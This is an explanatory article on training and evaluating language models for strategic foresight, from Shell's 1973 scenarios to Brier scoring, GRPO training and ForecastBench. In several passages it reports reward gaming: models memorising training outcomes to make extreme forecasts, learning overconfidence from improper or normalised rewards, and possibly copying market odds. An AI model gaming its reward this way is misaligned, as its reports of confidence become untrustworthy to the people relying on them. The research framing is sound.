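# Training AI Systems for Long-Range Strategic Foresight and Testing Whether They Do It Well

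## What strategic foresight involves and why it is hard to score

Strategic foresight means preparing decisions for several possible futures when nobody can predict in detail which one will happen. Companies, governments and armed forces use it when they must commit money or people for a decade or more, as an oil company does when it builds a refinery. Researchers now study whether large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can do some of this work, and how to train them for it. The models already answer many short-range forecasting questions about as well as strong human forecasters, but forecasting is only one of the four tasks in strategic foresight.

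A point forecast gives a single probability or number for a precisely defined future event, such as a 30% chance that the price of oil will pass a stated level by a stated date. Finding weak signals means noticing early, little-noticed signs of a change that may become important. Building scenarios means describing how the present could develop into particular futures, to help people prepare rather than to predict what will happen. Exposing hidden assumptions means finding the beliefs that a plan depends on but that its makers have neither stated nor tested.

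### Shell before the 1973 oil embargo

Planners at Royal Dutch Shell attempted all four tasks in the years before October 1973, when oil-producing states imposed an embargo and cut production, and the price of oil quadrupled. The best-known account is in *Scenarios* (1985) by Pierre Wack, who from 1971 to 1981 ran the part of Shell's planning department that studied the business environment.

Shell had plenty of point forecasts. From 1965 its Unified Planning Machinery projected the whole business six years ahead, assuming that existing trends would continue. Michael Jefferson, who became Shell's chief economist in 1974, looked back at the price forecasts in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (Jefferson, 2022). In a January 1971 paper, Shell considered no oil price above $2.75 a barrel by 1975 or $3.50 by 1985. Jefferson recalls giving Shell's chairman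 a guess of $10 to $12 before joining the company.

Wack's team found the weak signals by comparing each producing country's oil reserves with its ability to spend oil income usefully at home. In every scenario the team tried, Iran's reserves would cover fewer and fewer years of production, so Iran had reason to stop expanding output and start raising prices. Saudi Arabia had the reserves to pump far more, but would soon earn more than it could spend. No country had both ample oil and ample use for the money. In February 1972 a trade paper printed a remark by the Saudi oil minister, Sheikh Yamani, that crude left in the ground would be more profitable than money in the bank. Someone who read only the remark might have taken it for bargaining talk, but the team's comparison gave a reason to believe it.

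Wack distinguished uncertainties from what he called predetermined elements, events that have already happened but whose consequences have yet to unfold. He gave the example of heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges. Anyone who knows it has fallen knows that something extraordinary will happen downstream at Benares within days. By 1973 the team regarded an oil market disruption as predetermined, but its date, its size and governments' reactions as uncertain.

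In September 1972 the planners presented six scenarios to Shell's top management, in two families. In the A family, the oil supply was disrupted in 1975, when a price agreement with the producers was due for renegotiation. In its three versions, private enterprise dealt with the shortage, governments intervened, or nobody solved it and an energy crisis came. In the B family, there was somehow enough energy. One B scenario assumed ten years of low economic growth, and another assumed that everyone would muddle through.

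Shell's planners used the remaining B scenario to expose hidden assumptions. Managers expected to go on drilling, building refineries and ordering tankers, and the planners worked out three conditions that would have to hold for that to make sense, which they called the "three miracles". First, exploration would have to succeed in every oil province at once, although Shell's own staff put the chance of success in any one province at 30%. Second, producing countries would have to run down their reserves as their customers wished and let inflation erode the proceeds. Third, because there would be no spare capacity left anywhere, there could be no war in the region, no accident and no unusual peak in demand. The investment plans depended on all three conditions, though no manager had ever agreed to them.

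The scenarios put the disruption two years too late and the price too low. Jefferson reports that even the highest scenario in Shell's book of January 1973 had oil rising only to $6.15 a barrel. Wack concedes that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on the 1972 scenarios. Some of the actions that followed were expensive. Jefferson traces Shell's 1973 purchase of half of a nuclear reactor business to the early scenario work, and Shell gave up its share in 1981 after concluding that nobody could build the reactor profitably.

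Wack was also writing about his own success, and others have disputed parts of his account. The quality of the foresight is therefore still in dispute half a century after the outcome became known. Wack places "the Rapids", the image of a canoeist who hears white water around the bend, in the scenarios of 1973; Jefferson dates the term to a scenario book of October 1974, a year after the embargo began. The historian Jenny Andersson, in *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), describes how management writers built a legend on Wack's articles. Turnbull (2022), in *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’*, says another historian doubts that the scenarios affected Shell's strategy at all, but concludes from Wack's papers that they did. Turnbull adds that other oil companies were also warning governments of shortages.

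### Two meanings of the term

Some researchers use "strategic foresight" to mean accurate prediction. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) defines it as the capacity to form accurate judgments about uncertain, high-stakes business outcomes before they happen. The paper tests this by having models and managers rank crowdfunding projects by how much money each will raise. By this definition, the Shell team did rather poorly, because it missed both the date and the price.

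Others mean almost the opposite by strategic foresight. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) describes scenario planning as a way to prepare for the future without trying to forecast it, and judges scenarios by criteria such as plausibility and internal consistency. *From Prediction to Foresight* (Pérez-Ortiz, 2024) likewise distinguishes prediction, which yields one likely outcome, from foresight, which explores a range of them. Shell's planners also worked this way, according to *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013), a history by a former Shell scenario planner and a former Shell executive. They avoided probabilities and required only that a scenario be plausible. They valued scenarios for the conversations in which managers could safely reveal and challenge their assumptions.

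Strategic foresight here means preparing for the future by looking for early signs, building scenarios and testing assumptions. Accurately predicting a single event is point forecasting. The two activities still need each other. A planner who finds a hidden assumption will want a forecast of how likely it is to fail. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), notes that a 20% chance of some event tells a decision-maker little about whether a given course of action would change that chance. It advises planners to use forecasts to structure scenarios and to ask conditional questions about how the outlook would differ under different policies.

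### How to score a forecast

Unlike the other tasks, point forecasts can be graded with arithmetic. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all questions. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Someone who answers 0.5 to every question scores 0.25.

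The squaring matters. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p and reports q. The score the forecaster should expect is then

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only the term (q − p)² depends on the report, and it is smallest when q equals p, so forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule. If the score were instead the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, a forecaster who believed the probability was 0.8 would do better to report 1, which has an expected penalty of 0.20, than to report 0.8, which has one of 0.32. A model trained on that score would learn to exaggerate its confidence.

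Forecasters also look at calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen. Of all the events given a 70% chance, about 70% should occur. But a forecaster can be well calibrated without being able to tell which events are more likely than others. For example, someone who knows that a fifth of the startups in a group will fail can give each one a 20% chance of failing and be perfectly calibrated.

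Even a proper score depends heavily on the question asked. Suppose a Shell planner in September 1972 had put the probability of a major oil supply disruption at 0.8 by the end of 1975 and 0.2 by the end of 1973. The disruption came in the autumn of 1973, so the 1975 forecast scores 0.04 and the 1973 forecast scores 0.64, though both express the same understanding of the oil market. Shell's actual scenarios can't be scored this way because the planners attached no probabilities to them. The three-miracles scenario was useful precisely because managers came to see that it could not happen, yet it would fail any measure of accuracy.

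### Training a model by reward

A language model is a program that uses billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to produce text one word or piece of a word at a time. Developers first fit the parameters to a huge body of text so that the model predicts what comes next. In reward training, or reinforcement learning, the model then writes several answers to the same question, and each answer receives a number called the reward. An algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-reward answers more probable. After many thousands of questions, the model produces far more of whatever earned reward, even if the developers intended something else.

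Point forecasts can be trained with an outcome reward, which is based on what actually happens. The model states a probability, and at the question's resolution, when the outcome becomes known, a program turns the Brier score into a reward, with a lower score earning more. A scenario or a list of hidden assumptions has no resolution, so developers must use a rubric reward, in which a judge, often another language model, grades the answer against written criteria. *Future-as-Label* (2026), which presents a method for training forecasters on real outcomes, points out that such judges re-examine the same information the forecaster already had and can pass their own biases into the reward. An outcome adds evidence that did not exist when the model made its forecast.

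### The slow-resolution problem

The horizon of a forecast is the time between making it and learning the outcome, and strategic forecasts have long horizons. A model that answers a ten-year question in 2026 gets no reward for its answer until 2036. If the developers then adjust the model and ask it new ten-year questions, they won't learn whether the adjustment helped until 2046.

The long wait for outcomes hampers testing as much as training. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) say the gold standard is to ask a forecaster unresolved questions, wait, and score the answers, which they note can take months or years even for ordinary benchmarks. Over ten years, the model under test will become obsolete. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate model in the tournament that Csaszar and colleagues reported in February 2026, already has successors.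 A score obtained in 2036 could still help researchers judge a training or prompting method that remains in use, but it would come too late for a manager deciding whether to rely on the model. Researchers have learned little so far from long-range questions, and forecasts about AI are one example. Sarma and colleagues find that the field lacks resolved forecasts for checking calibration. Meanwhile, the median date that AI researchers gave for machines outperforming humans at every task moved 13 years earlier between two surveys a year apart.

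Asking very many questions at once might make up for the wait. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing two models by subtracting one's score from the other's on each question and averaging the differences. If the differences have standard deviation s and the n questions are independent, the standard error of the average is s/√n, and the average is statistically significant at the 5% level when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If s = 0.1 and the average improvement in Brier score is 0.01, then 0.01 must be at least 1.96 × 0.1/√n, which requires at least 385 questions. Even then, a true improvement of 0.01 would reach significance only about half the time, because the measured average falls below the true one about as often as above it. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 785 questions.

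The standard deviation of 0.1 is an assumption, but a simple case shows why it is reasonable. Suppose one forecaster states the true probability of every event and another is off by ten percentage points each time. By the formula above, the error worsens the second forecaster's score by an average of (0.1)² = 0.01 per question, which is the gain in the example. For events with a true probability of one half, the differences between the two scores have a standard deviation of exactly 0.1. The standard deviation may be larger or smaller for real pairs of models, and the required number of questions grows with its square, so it is about 1,540 at 0.2 and fewer than 100 at 0.05.

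A forecasting platform can easily supply a few hundred questions, but they may not be independent. Questions put to forecasters in 1972 about inflation, tanker orders, Japanese growth or the price of coal in 1975 would all have depended on the 1973 oil embargo. A forecaster who tended to predict disruption would have beaten a complacent one on nearly all of them, so the whole list would have provided little more information than a single question. Paleka and colleagues point out that this correlation even rewards gambling. When an election is at even odds, a forecaster can pick a winner and answer every related political question as though that candidate had won. This forecaster will fail badly half the time, but has a far better chance of topping the ranking than a calibrated rival.

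Statisticians correct for related questions by treating each group as a cluster. Miller found that on one reading test, with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was about three times the naive one. Tripling the standard error means the test needs nine times as many questions, so the 400 above would become roughly 3,500. But the correction assumes that the clusters are independent, and ten-year questions asked at the same time all resolve within the same decade, so they are exposed to the same wars, recessions and inventions. If every pair of score differences has even a small correlation r, the standard error never falls below s√r, however many questions one adds. With s = 0.1 and r = 0.01, that floor is 0.01, which is as large as the gain and about twice the largest standard error that would make the gain statistically significant. Lowering it would require questions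 from more decades.

Developers can avoid waiting for outcomes by training and testing models on past events whose results they already know. *Future-as-Label* does this by showing the model only information from before a cutoff and basing the reward on what happened afterwards. The risk is leakage, in which information about the outcome reaches the model despite the cutoff. Paleka and colleagues note that training questions can give away the answers to later ones, as when a model trains on a question about who won an election before one about the primaries. They add that sorting the questions by date still does not reproduce the task of predicting events further in the future. A model trained on text from the past decade has already been exposed to that decade's outcomes, so a clean test of ten-year forecasts for 2026 would need a model trained on nothing written after 2016.

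## Training experiments that reward correct forecasts

Developers can train a model on real outcomes without waiting ten years if they choose questions that resolve within days or months. Several research groups have done this since 2025, and their models have become clearly better at short-range point forecasts. Researchers don't yet know whether such training also helps with questions about the next decade.

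### How the training loop works

Training starts with questions whose answers a program can look up later. Many come from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet money on events and the price of a bet serves as the crowd's probability. *Do Your Own Research* (2026), which trains a model to search for evidence before it forecasts, uses only Polymarket questions with at least $5,000 of trading and a price between 10% and 90%. The price range excludes questions the crowd had effectively settled.

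News articles supply many more questions. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) had one language model write up to three questions about each of 248,321 articles and another model check them. They kept 52,183 of about 745,000 candidates. More than 40% of the questions that passed the first checks contained their own answers. Training a model on unfiltered questions made it worse at forecasting.

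The developers then choose a date for each forecast and withhold everything published later. Some put a few news passages into the prompt, and others let the model search a dated archive. In *Future-as-Label*, a separate program uses later information to determine the outcome, which the forecasting model never receives.

The model answers each question several times, typically 4 to 16. Its choice of words is partly random, so the answers differ in their reasoning and probabilities. Once the outcome is known, a program scores every answer. Nobody has to write a correct line of reasoning for the model to copy, which would be hard for an uncertain event.

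Most of these experiments reinforce the better answers with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that the Chinese company DeepSeek published in 2024. GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average for its group. Suppose a model forecasts an event four times, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, and the event happens. If the reward is the negative Brier score, the answers receive −0.36, −0.16, −0.09 and −0.01, for an average of −0.155. Subtracting the average from each reward gives advantages of −0.205, −0.005, +0.065 and +0.145. The algorithm then makes the model more likely to produce the answers with positive advantages and less likely to produce the others.

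The forecast of 0.9 gained the most, but 0.7 is the best forecast if events of this kind happen 70% of the time. In that case, 0.9 will come out ahead on seven questions in ten and lose heavily on the other three. Averaged over many such questions, the advantages are −0.055, +0.025, +0.035 and −0.005, and the highest, +0.035, belongs to 0.7. The training works only because it averages over many questions.

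### From market questions to open-ended ones

An early demonstration was *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), which trained a 14-billion-parameter model on more than 110,000 resolved Polymarket events. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that training improved the model's Brier score from 0.214 to about 0.197, the level of OpenAI's o1, then a leading reasoning model. No model alone beat the market's Brier score on the 1,265 test questions. All the models made money in a simulation where they bet one share on every question, but when the market was highly confident, the best of them did no better than chance at betting against it.

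A model that reasons badly still has a good chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and training then reinforces the bad reasoning. Chandak and colleagues therefore used open-ended questions, such as who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. The model has to think of the candidates itself, then give one short answer and a probability q that the answer is right. A correct answer scores 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one scores −q².

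This reward gives the model little reason to guess on hard questions. If its best guess has probability p of being right and it reports a confidence of q = p, its expected reward is p². A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.01 on average, barely more than the zero for answering "Unknown" with no confidence. A model trained on this reward answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. The researchers then added one point for every correct answer. The extra point does not depend on q, so the model still does best by reporting its true confidence, but the 10% guess now earns 0.11 on average. The share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%, and accuracy rose.

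The resulting model, OpenForecaster-8B, has 8 billion parameters. On 302 test questions from May to August 2025, it had a better average score than GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model with 15 times as many parameters, though OpenForecaster-8B got only a third of the answers right.

This experiment comes closest to training a model to generate possibilities, as a scenario writer must, but the task is still very different from scenario writing. About 65% of the answers in the training set name a person or a place. The model submits a single guess, and the scoring treats all other possibilities as having probability zero, although Chandak and colleagues note that a forecaster should ideally list every possibility. They left out long-form forecasts because it is unclear how to grade them.

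Some of the improvement also came from hedging rather than from better answers. One question was which country would face a new 25% US tariff by 30 July 2025. Before training, the model answered South Korea with 85% confidence. Halfway through, it gave South Korea 60%, and later it favoured China with 30%. The correct answer was India, which the model never gave, yet its score improved at each step because it was less confident in its wrong answers.

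In a smaller comparison, training on yes-or-no questions alone hardly improved the model's score on open-ended ones, and training on open-ended questions alone did not help with yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The researchers had to mix the two to improve both. If skill transfers so poorly between two formats of point forecast, there is little reason to assume it will carry over to building scenarios or finding hidden assumptions.

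### Learning from tomorrow's news

Training on past events always carries some risk of leakage. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of that risk by training on events that have not happened yet. At eight each evening, its system gives a model 500 questions that should resolve the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be 84 or 85°F. The model must search the web at least once before it answers, and it answers each question four times. The system stores the searches, reasoning and forecasts. The following evening, it looks up the outcomes, assigns the rewards and updates the model.

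The researchers ran this loop for eight days on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They tested each day's version on the same 500 questions and found that accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved. The trained models also did better on multiple-choice and numerical questions, although they had trained only on yes-or-no questions. This transfer result is more encouraging than Chandak and colleagues', perhaps because these models also practised searching, which helps with any format.

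Two features of the set-up limit what can be concluded from the gains. The models could visit prediction markets and betting sites, so they may partly have learned to find the crowd's forecast and repeat it, a question Han and colleagues leave open. The system also discarded about 36% of the questions because, even with a horizon of one day, reporting delays meant it couldn't retrieve their answers the next evening. The researchers name longer delays as a problem for future work.

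### A forecaster for supply disruptions

In *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning*, Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B to predict sudden worsening in an index of supply problems, for 25 countries and 88 types of product. The model uses recent news and the latest index values to estimate the probability that the index will rise next month by more than one standard deviation of its usual monthly changes. Its reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, which is another proper scoring rule. The training set had 4,972 questions and the test set had 452 later ones.

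Training cut the model's Brier score (lower is better) from 0.1433 to 0.0791, while GPT-5 scored 0.1203. Forecasting the historical rate of disruptions for every question scored 0.0952, better than both GPT-5 and the untrained model. Much of the gain therefore came from no longer overestimating the chance of a rare event. But the trained model also got better at telling risky cases from safe ones. Of the 10% of cases it rated most likely to be disruptions, 35% were, compared with 13% before training and about 10% of all cases.

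The model's reasoning also changed. Turtel and colleagues had another language model check the written reasoning for specific habits. The share of answers that started from a base rate (how often such events happen) rose from 9% to 50%. The share that used an explicit forecasting model, such as assuming that a trend would continue, rose from 25% to 96%. But the share that linked particular news to its likely effect on supply rose only from 67% to 70%.

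This suggests that the model mainly learned to do statistics with the index. The paper does not compare the model with a forecaster that has the index values but no news, so the news's contribution is unknown. That matters for strategic foresight because people hope models will pick up early signs from text. The test also covers only four months, so a single shock to world trade could have affected many of the 452 questions.

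### Forecasting one event at several dates

Resolved events are scarce, so it helps to use each one more than once. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had a model forecast the same event on several dates before it resolved, searching only the news available on each date. The starting model was GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters. Its 1,028 Polymarket events yielded 3,965 dated forecasts, half of them made eight days or less before the event closed.

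One outcome can grade forecasts made on many dates, because the best forecast on each date depends on the evidence available then. Suppose the evidence three weeks before a vote supports a 40% chance that a bill will pass, and the evidence two days before supports 85%. Under a proper scoring rule, the model does best on average by reporting 40% on the early date and 85% on the late one, even though the same vote decides both scores. The model gets practice with both weak and strong evidence, but it does not get more independent outcomes. If the bill fails by one vote, all the high forecasts for it score badly.

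To measure the benefit of using several dates per event, the researchers trained another copy of the model on only one date per event, with the same amount of practice in each training step. They scored forecasts with a multi-option Brier score, which adds up the squared errors and runs from 0 to 2, with lower scores being better. The untrained model scored 0.731, the single-date copy 0.668 and the multi-date model 0.626. The multi-date model beat the single-date copy by 0.017 on forecasts made within three days of the outcome and by 0.072 on those made more than 14 days ahead. It scored about the same as Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 0.624, but did worse than the Polymarket crowd on the same dates.

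Ye and colleagues also identified two sources of a forecaster's errors. A model can fail to find the relevant evidence, or it can find the evidence and report the wrong probability. Under the Brier score, the average losses from these two failures add together.

Suppose the articles a model has found support a probability of 0.6 on a yes-or-no question, while the whole archive would support 0.8 in half of such cases and 0.4 in the other half. Measured against the whole-archive probabilities, a forecast of 0.6 has an average squared error of 0.2² = 0.04, which comes from the evidence the model failed to find. If the model reports 0.7 instead of 0.6, that adds another 0.1² = 0.01. Comparing 0.7 directly with the whole-archive probabilities gives the same total: (0.1² + 0.3²)/2 = 0.05.

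To separate the gain from finding better articles from the gain from making better use of evidence, the researchers saved the articles the model found before and after training and gave both sets to several models that could not search. The articles found after training improved every model's score, by 0.011 to 0.016. Replacing the untrained model with the trained one, while keeping the articles the same, improved the score by about 0.06. So roughly four-fifths of the total gain came from turning evidence into better probabilities. More than half of this larger gain appeared even when the models saw no articles.

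The smaller gain is more interesting for strategic foresight, because looking for evidence is closer to looking for weak signals. To achieve it, a model seems to need to do its own searching during training. When Ye and colleagues retrained GLM-4.5-Air with the method of Chandak and colleagues, which supplies the articles, the model searched and read less than before, making 8.3 tool calls per forecast instead of 12.4. Its Brier score on the Polymarket questions got slightly worse, at 0.765. The comparison is a little unfair, because that method trains the model to give one guess, and the researchers had to spread the remaining probability evenly over the other options.

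The four main experiments since December 2025 are compared below. They used different questions and scoring scales, so their gains cannot be ranked against each other.

| Experiment | Parameters | Training data | Horizon | Result of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chandak and colleagues | 8 billion | 52,183 open-ended news questions and 2,000 yes-or-no questions | Evidence stops one month before resolution | Better score than GPT-OSS-120B on 302 questions |
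| Han and colleagues | 3 to 8 billion | 500 new questions a day for 8 days, about a third discarded | One day | Better accuracy, Brier score and calibration |
| Turtel and colleagues | 120 billion | 4,972 questions on supply disruptions | One month | Brier score from 0.1433 to 0.0791 |
| Ye and colleagues | 106 billion | 1,028 events, 3,965 dated forecasts | Median of 8 days | Brier score (0 to 2 scale) from 0.731 to 0.626 |

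### How normalisation can distort probabilities

Even with a proper scoring rule, the training algorithm can keep a model from learning to report honest probabilities. For each question, standard GRPO samples a group of answers, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The division puts the rewards for all questions on a similar scale, but *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) showed that it also pushes models towards overconfidence on yes-or-no questions. Ye and colleagues extended the analysis to questions with more than two possible outcomes.

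The four forecasts from the earlier example show how it happens. The event again has a true probability of 70%.

| Forecast | Advantage if the event happens | Advantage if it does not | Average advantage | Average after dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.205 | +0.295 | −0.055 | −0.73 |
| 0.6 | −0.005 | +0.095 | +0.025 | +0.09 |
| 0.7 | +0.065 | −0.035 | +0.035 | +0.31 |
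| 0.9 | +0.145 | −0.355 | −0.005 | +0.33 |

The honest forecast of 0.7 has the highest average advantage before dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, but 0.9 overtakes it afterward. The standard deviation of the four rewards is 0.130 when the event happens and 0.236 when it does not. Dividing by the larger number when the event does not happen shrinks the heavy penalty for forecasting 0.9, relative to the advantage that forecast receives when the event happens. This weakens the penalty that had discouraged overconfidence.

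Ye and colleagues give a formula for the probability that the distorted reward actually favours. It divides the true probability of each outcome by the standard deviation of the rewards under that outcome, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Leaving out a tiny constant, the example gives

(0.7/0.130) / (0.7/0.130 + 0.3/0.236) ≈ 0.81.

The model therefore learns to move from 0.7 towards 0.81. That forecast isn't stable either, because the standard deviations change as the forecasts do. Bereket and Leskovec found that the bias becomes more extreme once a model is very overconfident. With three or more possible outcomes, dividing by the standard deviation can also flatten the probabilities or shift them from one outcome to another.

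The remedy is to subtract the average and skip the division. Ye and colleagues prove that subtracting the average keeps the direction of the expected update and multiplies its size by 15/16 for a group of 16 answers. They also trained two models that differed only in whether the division was used. The model trained with it scored 0.763, worse than before training, and the one trained without it scored a better 0.673. The two did not differ significantly in how often their top choice was right, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

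### Drift to extremes and noise from chance

Even with the division removed, models can drift towards forecasts of 0% and 100%. Each event in the training set has only one outcome, so a model that sees the same questions many times can raise its reward by memorizing the outcomes and making extreme forecasts. Memorizing them doesn't help it forecast new events. Lee and colleagues warn of this risk and suggest stopping training early, among other measures.

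Chance outcomes also make learning slow. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, an Oxford thesis, isolated this effect using school arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75. Levy trained one copy of a small model on the true answers. For another copy, Levy randomly replaced each answer with 100 or 0 to imitate learning from events that either happen or don't. An answer of 60, for example, had a 60% chance of becoming 100. After 512 problems, the copy trained on true answers got about 75% right. The copy trained on random draws got about 65%, which was worse than the roughly 67.5% scored by a third copy rewarded only for formatting its answer correctly.

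Levy saw something similar with real questions, where models trained on the outcomes of resolved events ended up answering 50% to everything. But Levy had used standard GRPO without removing the division, and wrote in an October 2026 note that this weakens the results. Ye and colleagues later succeeded with about a thousand events, which shows that larger models can learn despite the noise. Their training took about 62 hours on 136 high-end processors.

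Training on a prediction market's price instead of the outcome can reduce the noise. A price of 70% gives the model much more information about the right forecast than a single yes or no. Levy trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on prices from 512 Polymarket questions. Given the same short news summaries, it matched the market more closely than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a far more capable general model. Lee and colleagues argue that prices are better targets when similar events are rare, and outcomes are better when they are common. They add that training only on prices makes it hard for a model to forecast better than the market.

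### Why the horizons stay short

Developers want to train on events that took place after the model's existing training data ends, so that it cannot recall the outcomes. Ye and colleagues used a model published in July 2025 and forecasts dated from August 2025 to February 2026. A question that opens and resolves within such a window has a horizon of at most seven months. *Do Your Own Research* uses horizons of up to 90 days. An older model would allow a longer window, but Lee and colleagues point out that it would also be a weaker forecaster. They also warn that a model trained on a single period may learn habits that suit only that period. For instance, a model trained on economic indicators from a boom may do badly in a recession.

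None of the four main experiments trained a model on short-range questions and then measured its accuracy on long-range ones. Chandak and colleagues gave their model questions that resolve as late as 2028, but could only check whether its probabilities were logically consistent. Turtel and colleagues leave longer horizons to future work. Ye and colleagues found a larger gain beyond 14 days, which is encouraging, but their training data included forecasts from that range, and two weeks is much shorter than ten years. A forecaster can often assume that present trends will continue for two weeks, but assuming this for ten years is much riskier, as Wack's team warned Shell's managers before the 1973 embargo.

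Lee and colleagues propose a way to train on long-range questions before they resolve. Developers could score today's forecast against a market price from some months later or, where no market exists, against the model's own later forecast, made with newer information. A ten-year question would then give some feedback within a year. But the model would be learning to predict what forecasters will soon believe, so if they all underestimate the risk of an oil embargo, the model will learn to do the same.

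### What earns no reward

In all these experiments, a model gets no reward for writing a scenario or exposing an assumption unless doing so changes its final probability. Suppose two models in September 1972 had put the chance of a major oil supply disruption by the end of 1975 at 0.8, and only one of them had worked out Shell's three miracles. Both would have received −0.04, so training would not have favoured the one with the better analysis. If the analysis had raised that model's forecast from 0.6 to 0.8, its reward would have been 0.12 higher as a result.

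Even when good analysis improves a forecast, the reward is not specific to that analysis. GRPO applies the same advantage to everything the model wrote in an answer, including irrelevant remarks. Some developers use rubric rewards to grade the reasoning itself, but this can introduce the judge's biases.

Work that helps only later is especially hard to reward. Ye and colleagues let their model keep a notebook of evidence and open questions for the next forecast date. The version with the notebook did slightly worse than the one without. The researchers suggest that this is because training rewarded each forecast separately and gave the notes no reward for improving later ones. A planner's list of assumptions to watch is similar to this notebook, but its benefits may take years to appear.

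The model also never chooses what to forecast, because every question comes from a market, a news article or a program. It therefore gets no practice at noticing changes that nobody has asked about yet.

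## Live forecasting tournaments

In a live tournament, people and AI systems forecast events that have not happened yet, and the organisers score the forecasts once the outcomes are known. Models cannot have memorised these outcomes from their training data. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, says one such tournament has no risk of contamination for this reason. Most earlier claims that models had matched the best human forecasters relied on past events. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of 11 analyses by the forecasting site Metaculus, does not accept those claims as conclusive, partly because information about the outcomes may have leaked to the models.

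Copying can still distort a live tournament. A model with web access can look up a betting market's odds and repeat them, and a human entrant can ask a model for a forecast. The organisers of the three tournaments below dealt with copying differently.

### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people whose forecasts in earlier tournaments were unusually accurate. Each round has 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from public data series such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed clashes. The other half are market questions, taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. An example is whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup.

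The superforecasters answered only once, in July 2024, and the current AI systems have answered none of the same questions, so the institute adjusts each score for question difficulty to compare them. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) uses the public code and data to show how this works for market questions. A question's difficulty is the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due. A forecaster's adjusted score is their Brier score minus the market's, so a negative score means they were more accurate than the market. On the 57 market questions from July 2024 that have resolved, the superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market 0.1003, which gives the superforecasters an adjusted score of −0.0173.

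The leaderboard adds the average difficulty of all market questions back to the adjusted score and converts the result, B, to an index of (1 − √B) × 100. A perfect forecaster gets 100, and one who always answers 0.5 gets 50.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from the forecasting company Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in the same direction, 41% of the time. Two entries from xAI had p-values of 0.16 and 0.15, and one from Google DeepMind had a p-value of 0.14. All four p-values are well above the usual threshold of 0.05, but that can also mean that there were too few questions to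 detect a real difference.

Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which no AI system had done before. On dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard. In January 2026, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds had measured a gap of 0.017 Brier points between the superforecasters and the best models (*LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*). They extrapolated that the gap would close in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

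The institute cautioned that its comparison with the 2024 forecasts is a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time, and that the rankings may shift as more questions resolve. It also noted that the confidence intervals overlap so much that the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December.

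### Objections to the human baseline

Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by superforecasters and so has a commercial interest in the matter, disputed the finding within days. In *Not So Fast* (2026), the company objects first that the AI systems keep improving while the human scores date from July 2024. It adds that another one-off round would become outdated in the same way, and it would prefer a continuous competition in which both sides update their forecasts.

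ForecastBench measures both superforecasters and AI systems against market prices from the time of their own forecasts, so an old human baseline doesn't automatically favour the AI systems. If traders using AI have made prices more accurate since 2024, beating the market by the same margin is harder now. Dominus checked for another possible bias, since the market may be easier to beat on some kinds of question than on others. Allowing for the mix of questions the superforecasters happened to get changed their expected score by only 0.0006, slightly in their favour.

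Dominus found a problem with the published index. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although their forecasts and adjusted score had not changed. The index fell because it depends on the average difficulty of the question pool, which had risen. Anyone comparing the April and August figures would therefore see a decline in performance that had not occurred.

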